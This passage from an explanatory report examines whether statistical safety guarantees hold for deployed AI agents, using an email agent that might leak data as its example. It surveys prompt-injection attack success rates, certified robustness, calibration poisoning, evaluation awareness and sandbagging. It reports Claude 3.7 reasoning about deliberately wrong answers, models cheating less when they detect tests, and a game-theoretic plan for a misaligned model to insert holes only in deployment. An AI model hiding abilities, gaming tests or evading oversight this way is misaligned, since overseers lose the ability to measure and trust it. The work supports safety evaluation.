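*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) provides a guarantee of this kind for choosing a threshold, but it assumes independent draws from one distribution. If the mail changes, the company's winnings from October are no evidence about December. For changing conditions, Timans and colleagues reverse the bet, so that the company bets that messages *will* leak and raises an alarm if its wealth reaches $20. As long as the failure rate stays at or below one in 1,000, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however else the mail changes.

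This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed ones. If the failure rate jumps to one in 100 and the company happens to be placing the best bets for a jump of that size, the alarm sounds after about 200 messages, about two of which leak. If the rate only doubles, the alarm takes about 7,700 messages, or 39 days, and about 15 messages leak in that time.

Each bet also requires a grade for the model's output. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) recommends monitoring losses so that harmless changes, such as a wave of Christmas greetings, don't set off the alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reduces the grading required by combining a few human labels with a model's predictions.

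Leong instead monitors the classifier's scores, which requires no grades. The monitor detected 86.8% of the shifts in artificial streams, after about 40 inputs on average. But varied traffic like that found in real use raised the false alarm rate 5.4-fold, and the experiment measured changes in the scores, not in accuracy. For example, a filter that scores only the newest text in a forwarded thread would produce ordinary scores while the older text leaked. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns that a monitor may have almost no power to detect a shift its designers didn't anticipate when they chose what to measure.

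Adaptive thresholds and graded monitoring both rely on failures that have already happened. That is acceptable when a failure does little harm or can be reversed. If 15 telephone numbers leak before the alarm, the company can apologise and tighten the filter, but a stricter threshold is little help if the first leak is the whole customer database. The company could instead monitor near misses, such as forbidden requests that its access controls blocked, but it would need a reason to think that near misses become more frequent before a disaster.

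### When the wrapper has to refuse

Changing a threshold doesn't make the underlying model more accurate. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) calculated what this means for a wrapper that can withhold a model's answer.

Let μ be the model's base error, the share of all its answers that are wrong, and let α be the permitted error rate among the answers passed on. If the wrapper passes on a share *p* of the answers, then wrong answers that it passes on make up at most α*p* of the total. Wrong answers that it refuses make up at most 1 − *p*. So μ is at most α*p* + (1 − *p*), and the wrapper has to refuse at least this share of all cases:

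(μ − α)/(1 − α)

The largest model in Kotte's tests had a base error of 24% when finding names in news reports. To reach a target of 10%, a wrapper has to refuse at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of cases. If each answer is either right or wrong, 240 out of 1,000 are wrong. Refusing 156 of these leaves 84 wrong answers among 844, which is just under 10%. This minimum assumes the wrapper refuses only wrong answers. If its score were unrelated to the errors, it would have to refuse everything.

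For the email agent, the minimum is very low. If one message in 200 would leak and the target is one in 1,000, the filter has to block only 0.4% of messages, but it is hard to recognise which ones.

Kotte tested how often a wrapper could certify a target, using six open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were finding names, answering questions, taking multiple-choice tests and extracting structured records from documents. Combining models, datasets, confidence scores and four targets between 5% and 20% gave 716 configurations. At 90% confidence, a simple bound that allows for the worst possible spread of errors certified 51 configurations. A bound that uses the observed spread certified 72, and a betting method certified 80. None of the certified configurations exceeded its target on the main test data. But 72 of the 80 were for record extraction, where the average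 base error was only 3.3%. For most of the other tasks, the base error was far above the target.

The simple bound did better at looser targets. At a 30% target it certified 42 of 179 configurations, one more than the betting method and seven more than the bound based on the observed spread.

A shift can raise the base error, and with it the share of cases the wrapper has to refuse. Kotte calibrated wrappers on one dataset and used them on another, for example moving from news reports to social media posts, or from trivia questions to Google queries. All 16 transfers had a 10% error target, but the models' base errors on the new data were between 40% and 84%, so any valid wrapper would have had to refuse at least a third of the cases. Fixed thresholds exceeded the target in 14 of the 16 transfers, as did adaptive conformal inference at each of seven step sizes. In the remaining transfers,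 the wrapper let through few answers or none.

This is partly because Kotte's version of adaptive conformal inference counts a refusal as zero error. Its target therefore limits wrong answers to 10% of all cases, including refusals, so if it answers only half the cases, 20% of its answers can be wrong. It did much better on a milder shift, from earlier to later parts of the same datasets, where it reduced missed targets from 15 out of 25 to one.

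Kotte also built an anytime-valid monitor, which accepts an answer only if its score is above a threshold that the monitor can currently certify. It could not certify a threshold on any of the 16 transfers, so it stayed within the target only by refusing every answer. On easier data, it accepted 65% of one model's extracted records at a 10% target and 97% of another set of answers at a looser 40% target.

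The monitor needs a grade for every answer, including those it refuses. Kotte proves that without grades for refused answers, no wrapper that ever answers can guarantee an error rate below the target at all times under arbitrary shifts. Conditions could change so that the first answer it releases is wrong, which makes its error rate so far 100%. But the same argument applies to a wrapper that receives every grade, because it still has to act before it learns the next outcome. The monitor's theorem limits the average expected error over all past cases that scored above the threshold, including refused ones. To apply that limit to the next answer, the company again needs a transport assumption.

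One person would need three hours and 20 minutes to grade all 200 of the email agent's daily messages. A company that can spare this time could have that person check each message before it goes out, and so prevent leaks instead of counting them.

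## Does the guarantee hold against people who attack the system?

Suppose somebody outside the company wants its customer list and can write to the email agent. They will send whatever they think will make the agent pass on the list in a form that the filter misses, not a message drawn at random from October's mail. Exchangeability requires that the next case could have swapped places with any calibration case, which isn't true of a case somebody chose to get past the filter.

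Even if the filter's failure rate on ordinary mail is below one in 1,000, thousands of possible messages may defeat it. The bound only means that such messages are rare in ordinary mail. An attacker who finds one can send it every day, and the filter then fails on all of the attacker's mail. The remaining protection depends on how hard such a message is to find.

### Retrying at random

In the easiest case for the defender, the attacker doesn't know what works and keeps trying, with the same small chance *p* of success each time. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 10,000, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 30,000. The company needs about the same number of tests, 30,000 without a failure, to show that the failure rate is no higher than one in 10,000.

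The company can also limit attempts by blocking each sender after ten suspicious messages, which would reduce one sender's chance of success to about one in 1,000. But somebody with 1,000 addresses would still get 10,000 attempts.

Some requests are much more likely to succeed than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore models the unknown success probability with a beta distribution. Long campaigns then succeed less often than the simple formula predicts, because some requests hardly ever work. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on this older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten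 and 63% with 100. If all attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The difference is less reassuring if the attacker has several possible goals and can start with the easiest.

### Searching for failures

Attackers also learn from their failures. Opening a combination lock with four wheels of ten digits can take 10,000 attempts. If each wheel clicked at the right digit, 40 would be enough. A model's responses can provide similar clues when the attacker can see that some failed attempts came closer than others.

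An average failure rate also doesn't show whether an attacker can repeat a success. If the filter always misses the same few leaks, rather than missing leaks at random, an attacker who gets one message through can immediately repeat the success and share the message with others. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives a formula for the chance that the worst of *n* queries exceeds a given danger threshold, but it assumes that queries arrive at random, so it understates the risk from someone searching for the worst one.

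Developers now train models to do this search. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions. The email agent faces indirect attacks, which arrive through emails, web pages or files. These succeeded 3.77% of the time on average in OpenAI's tests. If attempts were independent and each had that chance of success, there would be about an even chance that at least one of 18 would succeed. But TechRepublic points out that the percentages describe OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

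People are also good at finding failures. Dziemian (2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models and succeeded against every model.

Even when every attack fails, the result is weak evidence about other attackers. After 6,000 attacks on one AI assistant failed, the programmer Willison (2026) observed that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through. The zero-failure bound puts the success rate of similar attacks below one in 2,000, but it doesn't apply to more skilled ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. That would put the attack success rate below 2.3% if the scenarios were a random sample of future attacks. Nobody can draw such a sample, because attackers can decide what to try after the test.

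### Allowing for small changes

One line of research restores the conformal guarantee against attackers who can make only small changes to an ordinary case. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) began this work with photographs, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a program name the wrong object. On three standard collections of images, ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% coverage target covered only 27%, 29% and 38% of attacked images.

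The remedy also works for the email filter. The company first finds a number *M* such that no permitted change can lower a message's score by more than *M*, then lowers the threshold by *M*. Suppose the 199 known leaks put the threshold for a 5% miss rate at 0.40, and *M* is 0.15. The filter now blocks every message that scores 0.25 or more. A leak that would have scored at least 0.40 unaltered still scores at least 0.25 after the attacker changes it, so the filter blocks it. If the original leak is exchangeable with the calibration leaks, it has at most a 5% chance of scoring below 0.40, so the miss rate stays at or below 5% whichever permitted change the attacker makes. But the filter now also blocks all the harmless mail that scores between 0.25 and 0.40.

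*M* is hard to find because a small change to the input of a large neural network can change its output a lot. Gendler and colleagues used randomized smoothing, which replaces the score with its average over many copies of the input, each with random noise added. Two nearly identical images produce nearly the same range of noisy copies, so their average scores must be close, whichever network is used.

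If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the attacker's change has size at most δ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the attacker can move the average score by at most δ/σ after it is converted to a position on the standard normal curve. For example, when δ is half of σ, an average score of 0.90 can't fall below 0.78. More noise reduces how far an attacker can move the score but makes the images harder to recognise.

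This proof needs the exact average, which would take infinitely many noisy copies. Gendler and colleagues used 64 or 256 copies and made no allowance for the sampling error. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) repaired the guarantee, but according to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), the repaired method often lists every possible label. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, made the correction with less computation. They count how many noisy copies score above a cutoff instead of averaging the scores, so they can use the Clopper–Pearson bound. On a collection of small photographs, this reduced the number of copies from about 2,000 to 150, which they still consider computationally intensive.

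*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) gives a robust guarantee using only one noisy copy of each input. However, the guarantee holds only on average over the noise, and an attacker can break it if the noise is fixed.

*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) avoids noise by using networks built so that their output can't change faster than their input. The paper reports a comparison with a leading smoothing method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels, using a 90% coverage target for both. The smoothing method listed all 1,000 labels every time, which guarantees coverage but is useless. The new method listed 111 labels on average, and the right one was among them for 97.4% of images. This result allowed only for changes of size 0.02, compared with 0.25 in the ImageNet tests by Gendler and colleagues.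 The method also doesn't work with every model. According to the paper, networks based on attention, which include today's large language models, generally lack the property it needs.

Another option is to compute the score only from things the attacker can't change, which makes *M* zero. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) takes this approach to detecting attacks on computer networks. The email company could similarly score each message using a log of which customer records the agent opened before writing it, because rewording the message would not change that log.

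### Rewording, new languages and long conversations

Small numerical changes are a poor model of what an attacker can do with text. Translating a customer list's headings into Finnish changes nearly every character but leaves the confidential information intact. Deleting the word "not" can reverse a text's meaning with a very small change. If the limit on the size of changes were large enough to include translation, it would also include most unrelated messages of the same length, and *M* would be so large that the filter had to block almost everything. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) likewise say in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* that guarantees for small perturbations don't naturally apply to attacks through prompts.

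The proof also assumes that the attacker starts with a randomly chosen leak and can only disguise it. A real attacker can choose the leak as well. If the filter misses 5% of undisguised leaks, the attacker can try to provoke one of those. Gendler and colleagues warn that their guarantee may fail if the original cases are not exchangeable or the size of the attack is unknown. For an email agent that anyone can write to, it is doubtful that the cases are exchangeable or that the size of the attack is known. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that users may expect more security from "guaranteed" robustness than the certificates provide.

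A strong guarantee for each turn can still give a weak guarantee for a long conversation. If a model has at least a 99% chance of staying safe on every turn, whatever has happened before, its guaranteed chance of staying safe throughout is about 61% for 50 turns and 37% for 100. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to improve on this by sorting the states of a conversation into groups and bounding the chance of staying safe within each group and when moving between groups.

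A test of single messages can't establish the 99% figure, because earlier turns can change how a model responds to later ones. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* found that models which seemed robust in static tests could quickly become unsafe in structured conversations.

### Tampering with the calibration set

An attacker who can alter the calibration set can weaken the filter before anyone uses it. With 199 known leaks and a 5% target, the threshold is the 10th smallest score. If the attacker replaced the ten lowest-scoring leaks with ones that are easy to detect, the threshold would rise to the original 20th smallest score. The miss rate would then be about 10%, although the company's calculation would still give 5%.

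*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) limits this kind of damage by dividing the calibration data into parts, calibrating on each one, and keeping only the labels that appear in a majority of the resulting lists. The company could divide its leaks into five parts of about 40 and block a message when at least three of the five thresholds require it. If someone tampered with only two parts, the decision would still match the other three whenever those three agreed.

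*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) extends smoothing guarantees to poisoned calibration data. Such defences work only if the attacker's changes stay within some limit, so the company also needs to control who can add or change calibration cases.

### Certifying against a stated distribution of attacks

Another approach is to define a distribution of attacks, draw a random sample from it and apply an exact binomial bound. The bound requires independent draws, which are easy to obtain because the tester makes them. Jawad and colleagues, for example, assume that the violations used to certify their language-model filter are independent draws from a fixed distribution of malicious inputs.

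Wang and colleagues did this for conversations. They took 68 harmful goals from an existing test set, 28 about chemical or biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each goal, they generated 100 related but less harmful questions and linked those with similar meanings. They then drew sequences of questions from a Markov process, in which the probability of each step depends on the current state. One of the four versions they used picked questions at random and sometimes added text meant to weaken the model's refusals. Two others followed chains of linked questions. The fourth chose the next question based on whether the model had refused the last one.

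For each goal and version, they sampled 50 conversations, and another model, GPT-4o, judged whether any response was harmful. They computed a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful response. For each model, the table gives the median intervals for cybercrime from the versions of the process that produced the lowest and highest figures.

| Model | Lowest median interval | Highest median interval |
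|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.4–54.8% | 43.2–71.8% |
| Mistral Large | 40.3–69.1% | 65.2–89.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.2–75.3% | 72.1–93.5% |

Even the best result, no harmful responses in 50 conversations, leaves an upper limit of 7.1% on the true rate of harmful responses. The medians also don't show how high the rates are for the worst goals. Each model has 272 intervals across the two subjects, so at 95% confidence up to about 14 could be expected to miss the true rate.

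The results also depend heavily on the distribution of conversations. The random version produced the highest figures for DeepSeek-R1 but the lowest for Claude Sonnet 4, so a tester who used only that version would have underestimated the danger from other kinds of conversation with Claude.

The lower limits are more useful than the upper ones. If a model gives harmful responses in at least 72% of conversations from a known distribution, anyone who can sample from that distribution can expect to succeed about that often, as judged by the same grader. This is strong evidence against a claim that the model resists attack. For DeepSeek-R1, the lower limit exceeded the failure rate on single questions by more than five percentage points in 157 of the 160 combinations of cybercrime goal and version.

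An upper limit on the probability of a harmful conversation doesn't protect against attackers who don't sample from the distribution. An attacker can use a conversation that the Markov process would produce once in a billion draws, or one that it could never produce. Wang and colleagues accept that the space of conversations is so large that a harmful one can be found for any language model, so they estimate a probability instead of trying to show that no harmful conversations exist.

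*BEAVER* (2025) also certifies risk over a stated distribution, but it calculates bounds on a model's behaviour for each prompt instead of relying on sampled responses. In a privacy test with 300 prompts, it showed with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in the distribution were risky for each of five models.

### Comparing safeguards

Defenders can reply that a measured attack success rate is useful even if it guarantees nothing about future attackers. If the same attacks work less often against one safeguard than against another, that is a reason to choose the first. In Gray Swan's test, for example, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5.

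Repeating a test can also show that a safeguard has become worse. If the attack success rate rises from 2% to 5% after an update, a standard significance test with about 600 independent attempts on each version has an 80% chance of detecting the change.

The cost of a successful attack can be more informative than how often attacks succeed, because attackers have limited budgets. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares the cost of making four models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A company choosing a model for its email agent could reasonably use this result, though an attacker with more money or a better idea might defeat the two that held.

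Comparisons like these require similar tests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them, because the rates measure different things or measure them badly. The setting alone can change the success rate substantially. VentureBeat reports that in a restricted coding environment, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% had succeeded by the 200th.

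The number of attempts can change which of two safeguards looks better. Suppose every request has a 1% chance of getting past the first safeguard on each attempt, while the second always fails on 2% of requests and never on the rest. With one attempt per request, the first fails half as often as the second. With 100 attempts, the first fails on 63% of requests and the second still fails on 2%. VentureBeat compared four developers in mid-2026 and found that only Anthropic published figures showing how attack success rates grew with repeated attempts.

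*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes weaknesses in such evidence that more data can correct from those it can't. Running the same attacks thousands of times would give the email company a precise success rate for those attacks. But if its developers had used those attacks to improve the filter, the rate could fall to zero while the filter remained just as vulnerable to new attacks.

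## Does it hold for a model that can tell it is being tested?

Even without an attacker, the zero-failure bound can fail if the model behaves differently in tests than in use. Suppose the email agent is careful in a nearly empty mailbox but copies confidential passages from old messages into new ones once the mailbox holds more than a year of mail. If the company runs all its tests in nearly empty mailboxes, the agent passes every one and then leaks in a real office. A safe agent would also pass every test, so the company can't distinguish the two by running more of these tests.

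A system can come to behave differently in tests without any motive. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Wilke and colleagues on digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and evolve. The experimenters wanted to avoid fast replication, so they checked replication rates during certain episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all the others. Training could have the same effect on a language model if it corrected failures only in situations that look like tests.

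Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, makes the problem harder to fix. The company can fill its test mailboxes with old mail, but a capable model may respond to cues the testers haven't thought of, such as a customer whose name appears nowhere on the web.

### How wrong can a tester be?

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, compares two models that behave identically except on inputs that contain a certain cue, where one of them is unsafe. A tester draws random test inputs, sees only the outputs, and estimates the average loss in use. Whatever method the tester chooses, the expected error for at least one of the two models is no less than

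(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

- ε is the share of test inputs that contain the cue.
- δ is the share of real inputs that contain it.
- *L* is how much the cue raises the unsafe model's average loss.
- *m* is the number of tests.

Suppose the cue occurs in one test message in a million but in half of all real messages, and the unsafe model fails whenever the cue is present and never otherwise, so *L* is 1. The cue has a 90.5% chance of never appearing in 100,000 tests, and the formula gives an expected error of at least 11 percentage points. If the cue never appears, the unsafe model passes every test and the zero-failure bound is 0.003%, although the model's failure rate in use is 50%.

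A short argument gives an even larger lower bound on the error. If the cue doesn't come up, the tester sees the same behaviour from both models and has to give both the same estimate. Their true failure rates are 0% and 50%, so the estimate is at least 25 points wrong for one of them. The cue doesn't come up at least 90.5% of the time, so the expected error is at least 22.6 points. Srivastava's bound is smaller because a looser step in the proof halves it.

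The tester would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of encountering the cue at least once, but only 300 if they guess that full mailboxes matter and include them in 1% of tests.

Srivastava also considers a tester who chooses each input based on earlier answers. If a random rule scatters the cue over all possible inputs, no strategy finds it faster than random guessing. But the cue is then as rare in use as in tests, and the minimum error falls to (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε), or about two in ten million in the example. An error that small matters only if a single failure could be catastrophic, so this result doesn't show that using earlier answers to guide the search is pointless in general.

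Searching for the cue can be hopeless if somebody has hidden it on purpose. In the cryptographic version, each input includes two strings, and the model misbehaves only if a secret function turns one into the other. Anyone with the key to this function can make matching pairs, so every real input could carry the cue, while a tester without the key has practically no chance of producing one. The proof relies on standard but unproven assumptions about cryptography. It also requires that the tester can't compute the function, since otherwise the tester could pick one string and calculate the other. Under that condition, a simple password would work as well, because nobody could find 40 random letters by trial and error. This part of the paper is about sabotage, and ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such a mechanism by accident.

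With access to the model's internals, a probe (a detector trained on the model's internal activations) might detect the dangerous state before any failure occurs. Srivastava calculates that if the probe is right 90% of the time on inputs both with and without the cue, an error of at most one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million samples, including samples from deployment. Grading about 18,400 random real messages would achieve the same precision without a probe.

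Srivastava's correction for the probe's mistakes is also wrong in general. If a tenth of messages contain the cue and the model fails on all of them, the formula with this probe gives a failure rate of 1.2% instead of 10%, however large the sample. To use the correction, the company would have to know how accurate the probe is on the dangerous state. It would need examples of that state to find out, and its tests never produced any.

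### What follows for a real model

The theorem concerns the worst case, and Srivastava acknowledges that it doesn't show typical trained models contain such cues. Suppose the company has other reasons to think there is only a 1% chance that its agent is the unsafe model in the example. After 100,000 clean tests, that chance is still 0.91%. Almost all of the company's confidence comes from those other reasons, so its safety case has to state and defend them.

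*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an argument that doesn't depend on the number of tests. If two models behave alike in every situation a test can contain, even unlimited data from that test can't distinguish them. This corresponds to Srivastava's formula when ε is zero and the minimum error stays the same however many tests the company runs.

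Santos-Grueiro also shows that a model can behave differently in tests and in real use only to the extent that its inputs reveal which one it is in. The probability of any action differs between the two by at most √(2*I*), where *I* measures how much the inputs reveal about whether the model is being tested. *I* is 0 if they reveal nothing and about 0.69 if they always reveal it. For this bound to guarantee a difference of at most 0.1 percentage points, *I* must be at most 0.0000005.

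Two demonstrations show the effect. In a simple computer game, an agent crosses a grid that contains deadly lava. Blue guardrails are always present in tests but only half the time in use. Across 100,000 simulated test episodes, a cautious agent failed 0.009% of the time, and an agent that took shortcuts when it saw few guardrails failed 0.008% of the time. In use, the cautious agent failed 0.024% of the time, and the agent that took shortcuts failed 48% of the time.

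Santos-Grueiro then trained a small Llama model to print a "refuse" label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announced deployment. On new prompts, the model printed the right label every time. When the announcements meant the same thing but were worded differently, it printed the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two thirds of cases. Such a switch is therefore easy to train deliberately, but this one depended on particular words rather than on any general idea of a test.

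### How well can models tell?

Current models can do much better than that. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions. After each record, they asked up to five questions, such as whether the conversation probably came from a benchmark. They chose the questions that worked best for each model. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random test record as more likely to be a test than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

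In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

Some of this ability may be a reaction to style. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in scores for real interactions depended on which model had written the replies. All the judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's replies the most like real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that detection largely failed when the format of the transcripts changed, with a best AUROC of 0.622. Even so, a model that behaves well only in a certain format will mislead a tester just as badly as one that understands what a test is.

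*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's attempt to remove the cues. The researchers started with real tasks that AISI staff had done with the coding assistant Claude Code. They had a model summarise the tasks, then ran them again in a simulation where Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and made up the tools' output. They then showed Claude models one real and one simulated record and asked which was the test. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

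That is close to guessing, but not close enough to support a low failure rate. In such comparisons, the best possible accuracy is ½ + *d* − *d*²/2, where *d* is the total variation distance between tests and use. An accuracy of 62% therefore implies that *d* is at least 13%, and an AUROC of 0.89 implies at least 53%. The email company needs *d* to be no more than 0.09%, which would limit any judge's accuracy to 50.09%. Even if a judge guessed right exactly half the time, it would take more than 800,000 comparisons to show with 95% confidence that its accuracy was no higher than 50.09%. Another judge might still detect a difference that this one missed, or this one might be hiding its ability. Li and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether models answer such questions honestly.

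The models could still recognise scenarios that gave them a chance to sabotage AI safety research. They often mentioned in their written reasoning how sensitive the task was. Better simulation can't remove this cue, but Souly and colleagues point out that it does no harm if equally sensitive tasks are just as common in real use. The model would then be just as suspicious there, and would presumably behave the same way.

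### Does it change what they do?

A model may recognise a test without acting on that knowledge. In AISI's scenarios, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. An automated grader flagged a few possible cases of sabotage by the four models in the study, but every flagged case that people reviewed was a false alarm. Souly and colleagues accept that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident of escaping detection, or after some trigger they hadn't tried. We would expect the same result from such a model as from a harmless one.

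Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and the effect reversed when the stated purpose was false. A company can't rely on tests being too strict, though, because the next model may interpret them differently.

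Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 may show the opposite effect. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. These are tentative results from one environment and a few days' work. If they hold up, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised could understate its failure rate by a factor of about five.

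Recognising a test can also inflate a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised that it was taking a web search test and decrypted the test's answers.

Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six open-weight models all distinguish tests from deployment in some of their layers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports that changing such an internal signal in a small model shifted the success rate of harmful requests by up to 7.5 percentage points, while random changes had no effect.

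Anthropic's investigators linked Claude Mythos 5.2's recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about which way those choices changed or by how much. The objection is fair, because correcting a measured failure rate requires knowing the size and direction of the effect.

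### Testing as a game

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to analyze what a clean test would reveal about a model that acts as if it had goals of its own. The analysis doesn't require the model to have real desires. Volkswagen's cars had no desires, but their software switched them to low emissions during official tests.

In their example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 uses if it writes no insecure code in the tests. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is misaligned, meaning that it gains something from each security hole it introduces in real use. If a misaligned model introduced holes in 1% of its work, in tests and real use alike, passing all 1,000 tests would reduce the chance of misalignment to less than one in 20,000. But a misaligned model that recognises every test can write secure code in all 1,000 tests and insecure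 code in all 10,000 uses. If so, the chance of misalignment is still 50% after the model passes.

Suppose the model can't tell tests from use, so it has to introduce holes at the same rate, *p*, in both. It passes the test with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ and then introduces 10,000*p* holes on average. The product of these two numbers is largest when *p* is 1/1,001. At that rate, a misaligned model has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it introduces about ten holes on average. A clean test lowers the chance that the model is misaligned from 50% to 27%.

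If a model has no information about whether it is being tested, the zero-failure bound holds even if the model is hostile. After 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.3%, or 30 holes in 10,000 uses. If the model also gains from ordinary use, even by a thousandth of what it gains from a hole, its best plan is to introduce no holes. The bound fails when the model has information about whether it is being tested.

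Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a few real tasks contain an unmistakable sign of deployment, such as a reference to this morning's news that proves to be true. The model can write secure code everywhere else, pass every test and introduce holes only when it sees the sign. Under the assumptions of the example, this is its best plan if the sign appears in more than about one real task in 1,000. If the sign appears in 1% of them, the model introduces 100 holes. More tests wouldn't expose the plan, because none of them contains the sign, and they would make it worthwhile even when the sign is rarer. With 10,000 tests, it is the model's best plan if the sign appears in just one real task in 10,000.

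Signs that appear only in tests are less of a problem if some tests don't have them. When the signs are absent, real use is more likely, so the model may risk introducing a hole. If it does so in one of the more realistic tests, the company can catch it.

### Hidden abilities

A model may also do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. This undermines tests for dangerous abilities, because a run of failures puts an upper bound on a model's ability only if the model was trying to succeed. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce Claude 3.7's written reasoning from a biology test, after it had read that a high score would prevent its release. The reasoning included a plan to stay below 50% by giving some wrong answers. It then raised the possibility that this was a test of ethics, and the model submitted correct answers.

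Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, propose a way to detect sandbagging from test scores alone. In their simulation, a model completes 50 tasks, and each answer gets a danger score from 0 to 90. If the total reaches a limit, the developer withdraws the model. Otherwise the model enters an unsupervised period, in which dangerous answers have no consequences for it. They calculate the best strategy for achieving a high total over both periods, which involves holding back during the test. The detection method measures how much more likely the observed scores are under this strategy than for an incompetent model, which always gives its least dangerous kind of answer.

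With a limit of 500, the method separated the two kinds of model almost perfectly in 10,000 simulated runs of each. With a limit of 100, which allows at most one extremely dangerous answer, it was almost useless even when the unsupervised period lasted only 100 steps. A sandbagging model under this stricter limit has to give its least dangerous kind of answer nearly every time, so its scores look like those of an incompetent model.

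The method is weakest when the developer tolerates no dangerous answers, which is when a safety case would need it most. Both kinds of model can then produce the same clean record, and no analysis of the scores can tell them apart. Dyer and colleagues also assume that the tester knows how likely each score is under both explanations, and they concede that a model aware of the method could sandbag in another way. A safety case can avoid the problem by showing that the model isn't yet capable of such planning, as Google DeepMind has tried to do.

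### Grading real messages at random

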